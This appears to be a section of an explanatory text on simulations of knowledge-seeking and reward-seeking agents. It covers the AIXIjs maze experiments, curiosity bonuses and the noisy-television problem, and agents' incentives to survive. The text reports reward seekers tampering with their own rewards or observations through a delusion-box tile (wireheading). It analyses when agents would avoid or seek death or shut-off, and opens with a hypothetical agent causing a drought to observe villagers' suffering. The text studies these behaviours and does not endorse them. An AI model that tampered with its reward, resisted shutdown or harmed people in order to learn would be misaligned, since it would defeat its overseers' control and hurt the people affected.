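The same reasoning applies to living things. An unfamiliar animal may be worth more to the agent alive than dead, because it goes on behaving in ways the agent can't yet predict. But if dissecting the animal would teach the agent more than watching it, the agent would dissect it. The agent might also cause a drought to learn how a village would respond, unless it could find out more easily another way, and it would treat the villagers' suffering only as something to observe.

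## Simulations and trained systems

Nobody can run a universal agent, but a simplified version will run on an ordinary computer if its world is small enough. Orseau and colleagues tried this in the 2013 paper that introduced the information-seeking agent, and reported that the agent behaved as they expected in a variety of toy experiments. The same paper proves how the agent should behave, so the experiments mostly illustrate the proofs.

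In 2017, Aslanides and colleagues built AIXIjs, which runs several kinds of universal agent in a web browser. They were the first to compare the three knowledge-seeking agents in a world with some structure. They describe their tests as the only experiments on AIXI's variants, but they overlook the toy experiments of 2013.

### A maze with a hidden dispenser

The world is a maze on a grid of 10 by 10 tiles, and the agent starts in the top left corner. At each step it can move in one of four directions or stay where it is. It observes four bits, which indicate whether each neighbouring tile is a wall. It also receives a number: −1 for an empty tile, −10 for bumping into a wall, and 100 when a dispenser releases a reward. The maze has one dispenser, which releases a reward 75 per cent of the time when the agent is on it. The dispenser looks exactly like an empty tile, so the agent can identify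 it only by receiving a reward there.

A reward seeker tries to maximise the number. For the knowledge seekers, it is just another part of the observation.

Several approximations make the agents computable. The first is a short list of candidate worlds. Even a six-by-six grid with two kinds of tile has about 70 billion possible layouts, too many to store, so Aslanides and colleagues use two smaller models. In the location model, the agent knows the whole maze except which of 100 positions holds the dispenser. In the tile-by-tile model, it doesn't know the layout or the number of dispensers, and it keeps separate beliefs about each tile.

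The second approximation is sampled planning. The agent simulates 600 possible futures rather than working through the whole tree, favouring actions that have done well in earlier samples, and takes the action with the best estimated value. Within each simulated future it also updates its beliefs, as the theory requires. The method is wasteful because the planner doesn't detect that a step left followed by a step right returns the agent to where it started. In his 2016 thesis, Aslanides calculates that planning time for the information seeker grows with the square of the number of candidate worlds, so doubling that number makes each decision take about four times as long.

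The agents look only six steps ahead. An agent with the same discount factor, 0.99 per step, but no cut-off would give those six steps about 6 per cent of the total weight it places on its future.

The main theorems about learning do not cover agents that use these shortcuts. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* states the optimality result for an agent that plans exactly up to the end of its lifetime. An agent that plans only six steps ahead assigns no value to an unexplored passage seven steps away, and may reach it only by chance. The theorems also describe long-run behaviour, whereas a typical simulation lasts 200 steps.

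The short horizon matters even more for survival. If all 100 positions are equally likely, the agent has 6.6 bits to learn about the dispenser. It can expect to gain only about 0.33 bits by visiting six new tiles. It would therefore accept certain death for an immediate gain of half a bit, although it could have learned more than ten times as much by staying alive.

### Hooked on noise

In one demonstration, Aslanides put a noisy tile next to the agent's starting position. The tile produced random observations from a large set, so each was less probable than anything the agent expected to see elsewhere. The square and entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched the tile for the rest of the run. The information-seeking agent ignored it and explored the maze normally.

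Orseau had predicted this behaviour when he told Muehlhauser that his early agent might stare at a detuned television. It is also the closest these simulations come to a delusion box that emits random bits, although the agent finds the noise in the maze rather than programming it.

The result is clear, but the test is limited. If every candidate world gives the tile the same random behaviour, as in the location model, the information seeker assigns the tile zero expected information gain from the start. The simulation then checks that the program follows the formula for information gain, but not how long an agent takes to recognise unfamiliar noise, which would be the harder problem for a universal agent.

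### Exploring without a noisy tile

Aslanides also ran each agent 50 times in the ordinary maze, for 200 steps each time, and recorded the share of reachable tiles it visited. The figures are means with one standard deviation.

| Agent | Location model | Tile-by-tile model |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | 77.2% ± 20.6 | 98.8% ± 0.9 |
| Square | 66.2% ± 27.4 | 86.9% ± 7.8 |
| Entropy-seeking | 65.9% ± 29.6 | 72.7% ± 10.0 |

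The information seeker came first under both models, but the evidence is much stronger under the tile-by-tile model. Under the location model, its lead over the square agent is 11 points, a little more than twice the standard error of the difference. Under the tile-by-tile model, the lead is 12 points, more than ten times the standard error, because the results vary much less between runs.

Under the location model, a single payout tells the information seeker where the dispenser is. It then has nothing left to learn, so every action is worth zero bits to it, and it wanders because the software breaks ties at random. An agent that happens to find the dispenser early spends most of the run wandering, which explains much of the variation. The other two agents stay on the dispenser because its payouts are the only thing they can't predict. Each step there has 0.81 bits of entropy, compared with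 zero elsewhere.

The agent's wandering is the closest these results come to testing the claim that a knowledge seeker loses interest in survival once it has learned everything. The agent did become indifferent to where it went, but no tile in the maze could harm it.

Under the tile-by-tile model, the information seeker doesn't run out of things to learn, because finding one dispenser gives it no information about the other tiles. In one run that Aslanides and colleagues show, the agent found the dispenser early, left it, and had explored more than 90 per cent of the maze by step 440. It was still learning from tiles it had already visited, but the gains from repeat visits shrink quickly. If the agent treats each visit as a toss of a coin whose bias it doesn't know, the expected gain from the first visit is about 0.28 bits. After nine visits without a reward, the expected gain from the next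 is 0.06 bits, and after 99 it is 0.006. Survival would therefore keep some value for this agent, but very little.

### Two results that the theory did not predict

The square agent explored 14 points more than the entropy-seeking agent under the tile-by-tile model. Aslanides found this counter-intuitive and suspected that the planner was responsible. To balance its samples, the planner needs an upper bound on the agent's utility. The square agent's utility can't exceed zero, but the logarithm in the entropy-seeking utility has no upper limit, so the programmer has to guess one. A guess that is too low makes the agent chase improbable observations, while one that is too high leaves the planner barely able to distinguish good actions from bad ones.

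The explanation is plausible, but the chasing would have to come from the approximation. In an exact calculation, an already unlikely payout attracts the agent less as its probability falls, even though it would be more surprising if it came.

Aslanides left the other result unexplained. Under the location model, both the square and the entropy-seeking agents collected more reward than the reward seeker, although they weren't trying to. The dispenser was the only source of both noise and reward, so they stayed on it once they had found it. But the reward seeker had the same beliefs and planner, and Aslanides expected its reward to be an upper limit for the others. He considered whether the planner finds entropy more easily than reward, but giving the reward seeker 2,000 samples per decision produced similar results. He also considered a bug, but thought it unlikely because the agents' code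 differs by a single line.

The upper limit assumes exact planning over the full horizon, which none of these agents does. An agent that maximises reward over the next six steps can earn less over 200 steps than one that explores for other reasons. That may or may not be the explanation here. A difference between two simulated agents can come from the planner as well as from their goals, and the same would be true in a simulation of survival.

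### Agents that can tamper with their inputs

AIXIjs also includes a small version of the delusion box. If the agent steps on the one blue tile in the maze, every later reward becomes the largest whole number that the programming language can safely handle, about 10^16. Aslanides tested a reward seeker, which searched for the dispenser until the blue tile came within its six-step horizon, then went straight to the tile. Afterwards every action brought the same reward, so the agent had no reason to do anything useful.

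The tile's reward is so large that an agent otherwise limited to 100 per step should head for the tile even if it thought the tile had only a one in a hundred trillion chance of working. So the demonstration shows that the planner can find the tile, but it shows little about how sure an agent has to be before it tampers with one with a smaller reward.

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, extended the software to four kinds of tampering. Their agents are "partially embedded", which means that the environment contains some of the agent's parts, such as its sensors or the function that computes its reward. The blue tile can do the following:

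- fix the reward at its maximum, as in the original demonstration
- replace the reward function with one that gives every state the maximum
- replace the observations, so that the agent seems to be surrounded by gold
- change the rule that produces observations, so that every tile looks as if it contains gold.

The last two attract an agent only if its reward is calculated from what it observes. If the reward depends directly on the true state of the maze, a false observation of gold earns no reward. Majha and colleagues ran all four versions in mazes between 7 and 20 tiles wide. Their agents sometimes missed the chance to tamper, but took it consistently when their planning horizon was long enough. The paper doesn't report the number of runs or any rates, so its results demonstrate the behavior without measuring how often it occurs. They support the prediction that a reward seeker will tamper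 when it can, even by the method that leaves it unable to observe the world.

All of these agents sought reward. The theory predicts that an information seeker that knows what the tile does in the original blue-tile maze should avoid it while still searching for the dispenser. A payout is the only sign of a dispenser there, so the agent could no longer find it if the tile fixed the reward at a constant. Once the agent has found the dispenser, it should be indifferent to the tile. An agent that doesn't know what the tile does may try it to find out, and in this maze it can't undo the change.

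An agent's willingness to experiment also causes problems for Majha and colleagues' definition of vulnerability to wireheading. They call an agent vulnerable if it chooses to behave differently from an agent that has no access to its own parts. A knowledge seeker that tests its delusion box once and then leaves it alone would count as vulnerable, even though it has not deceived itself.

Their paper describes two further kinds of tampering, which they did not simulate. An agent whose reward depends on its beliefs could edit the beliefs in its memory or the procedure that updates them. This could also threaten a knowledge seeker if its utility is computed from whatever beliefs are stored. For example, an agent with two candidate worlds could keep swapping its stored belief between 99 per cent for the first and 99 per cent for the second. If learning is measured as the divergence of new beliefs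 from old, each swap counts as 6.5 bits, and the agent can go on swapping forever. Each swap counts as zero if learning is measured as a drop in uncertainty, because the agent is equally sure before and after. AIXIjs uses the drop in uncertainty, which is safer here, though it was the riskier measure when death was represented as missing probability.

### The noisy-television problem

The agents in AIXIjs calculate their beliefs exactly from a short list of worlds. Most trained systems can't do this, because their observations are images and nobody has a list of the worlds that could have produced them. In such a system, a neural network usually chooses actions and gradually becomes more likely to choose those that led to reward. To make the system explore, researchers add a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for encountering something new.

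A simple bonus uses a second network that predicts the next observation. The larger its squared error, the larger the bonus. This is close to the utility of the entropy-seeking agent. If the predictor assumes that its errors follow a bell curve of fixed width σ, the surprise of an observation o is

−ln p(o) = (o − prediction)² / (2σ²) + constant

so a reward for squared error is a reward for improbable observations. The bonus has the same weakness. Suppose a light is on or off at random, which the network sees as 1 or 0. The best possible prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 at every step, however long the network trains. For a light that follows a pattern, the error falls towards zero as the network learns. An agent that has learned the pattern therefore prefers the random light.

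In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues added a television to a simulated three-dimensional maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. An agent with a prediction-error bonus took far longer to learn its way to the goal, because it could always get an unpredictable picture by changing the channel. An entropy seeker with a random delusion box can likewise produce its own surprise.

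The theoretical remedy is to reward information gain, and researchers have looked for ways to estimate it without a full list of worlds. One is to train several predictors on different samples of the agent's experience and reward the agent when their predictions differ. Suppose each predictor estimates how often the random light is on from its own 100 observations. The variance between their estimates is about 0.0025, while the squared error of each prediction is still about 0.25. After 10,000 observations the variance is 0.000025. The bonus fades as the estimates converge, even though the light remains random. Another method rewards the agent for improving its predictions, and this reward also goes to zero when there is nothing more to learn.

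*Intrinsic Rewards For Exploration Without Harm From Observational Noise* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2024) compares two kinds of curiosity in simulated mazes. One rewarded the agent for prediction error. The other rewarded it for how much an observation changed its estimate of the hidden variables behind its observations, which is much closer to the information-seeking utility. Noise hindered the agents rewarded for prediction error, but those with the second kind resisted it.

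This supports the theory's diagnosis, since rewarding changes in belief instead of surprise had the predicted effect. But it doesn't give a trained agent the guarantee that Orseau and colleagues proved, because their agent considers the true world among its hypotheses, whereas a network may lack the capacity to represent what it sees. Several predictors that share a blind spot can also agree on a wrong answer, which leaves the agent no incentive to look again. And a real television isn't pure noise, so even a perfect information seeker might have a good reason to watch it.

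### Staying alive in a game

Experiments on curiosity usually measure how much of a world an agent explores, or how well it later does at a task. Some also record whether the agent avoids dying in a game, but this is less relevant to the drive to survive than it seems.

In 2018, Burda's group also trained agents on video games using curiosity alone, with no score and no signal that a game had ended. The agents still tended to avoid dying. The researchers attributed this to death returning an agent to the beginning of the game, which it had seen many times and could predict well. The theory doesn't count this as death, because observations keep arriving and the same program keeps choosing actions.

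Suppose an agent that dies has to replay 50 familiar steps to get back to a new area, where it would earn a bonus of 0.2 per step. It then misses out on 10 points of bonus each time it dies. The agent is cautious because death returns it to familiar places, and if the game instead sent dead players to a level the agent had never seen, the same curiosity would give it a reason to die.

Other training set-ups stop counting reward when the game ends. A squared-error bonus is never negative, so a longer game can only increase the total. A flickering background worth 0.01 per step adds 10 points over 1,000 steps, and an agent may learn to stay alive for this alone. If the programmer subtracts 0.02 from the bonus at every step, the same game is worth −10, and an early death becomes the better result even though the agent is just as curious as before. Martin and colleagues proved the same dependence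 on the sign of the reward for universal agents.

A trained network doesn't need a concept of its own survival to dodge a monster. It may simply have learned that moving left when the monster appears leads to more reward. To find out whether the network protects itself in order to learn, an experimenter would have to vary what it could still learn and see whether its caution changed. Testing it with a threat that never occurred in training, such as a switch that turns the agent off, would also help.

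No experiment described here lets anyone switch off an information-seeking agent, puts the agent where it could be destroyed, or offers it control of its own inputs. The nearest is a demonstration in which Aslanides gave a reward seeker a strong belief that the tiles around it were traps, each with a penalty of 5 per step forever. The penalty for waiting in the corner was only 1 per step, so the agent stayed there for the whole run, although the maze contained no traps. An information seeker should step onto a tile even if it were 99 per cent sure of a trap, because the step would be worth 0.08 bits and waiting would be worth nothing.

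The maze with the hidden dispenser would suit a direct test. An experimenter could add a tile that the agent knows to be fatal, so that stepping on it leads to the same blank observation forever. Under the location model, and if its horizon is long enough to reach the unexplored tiles, the information-seeking agent should avoid the fatal tile until it finds the dispenser. It should then wander and eventually step on the tile. The entropy-seeking agent should stay on the dispenser and keep away from the fatal tile.

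The programmer would have to be careful about how to score the steps after the agent dies. On the AIXIjs website, Aslanides defines the square agent's utility at each step as minus the probability of the latest observation. A fully predictable step is worth −1, and a step on the dispenser is worth about −0.63 on average. If the agent received blank observations after death, every later step would be worth −1, so it would avoid the fatal tile while anything remained unpredictable. If the program stopped at death and counted later steps as zero, the agent would head for the fatal tile as soon as the tile came within reach.
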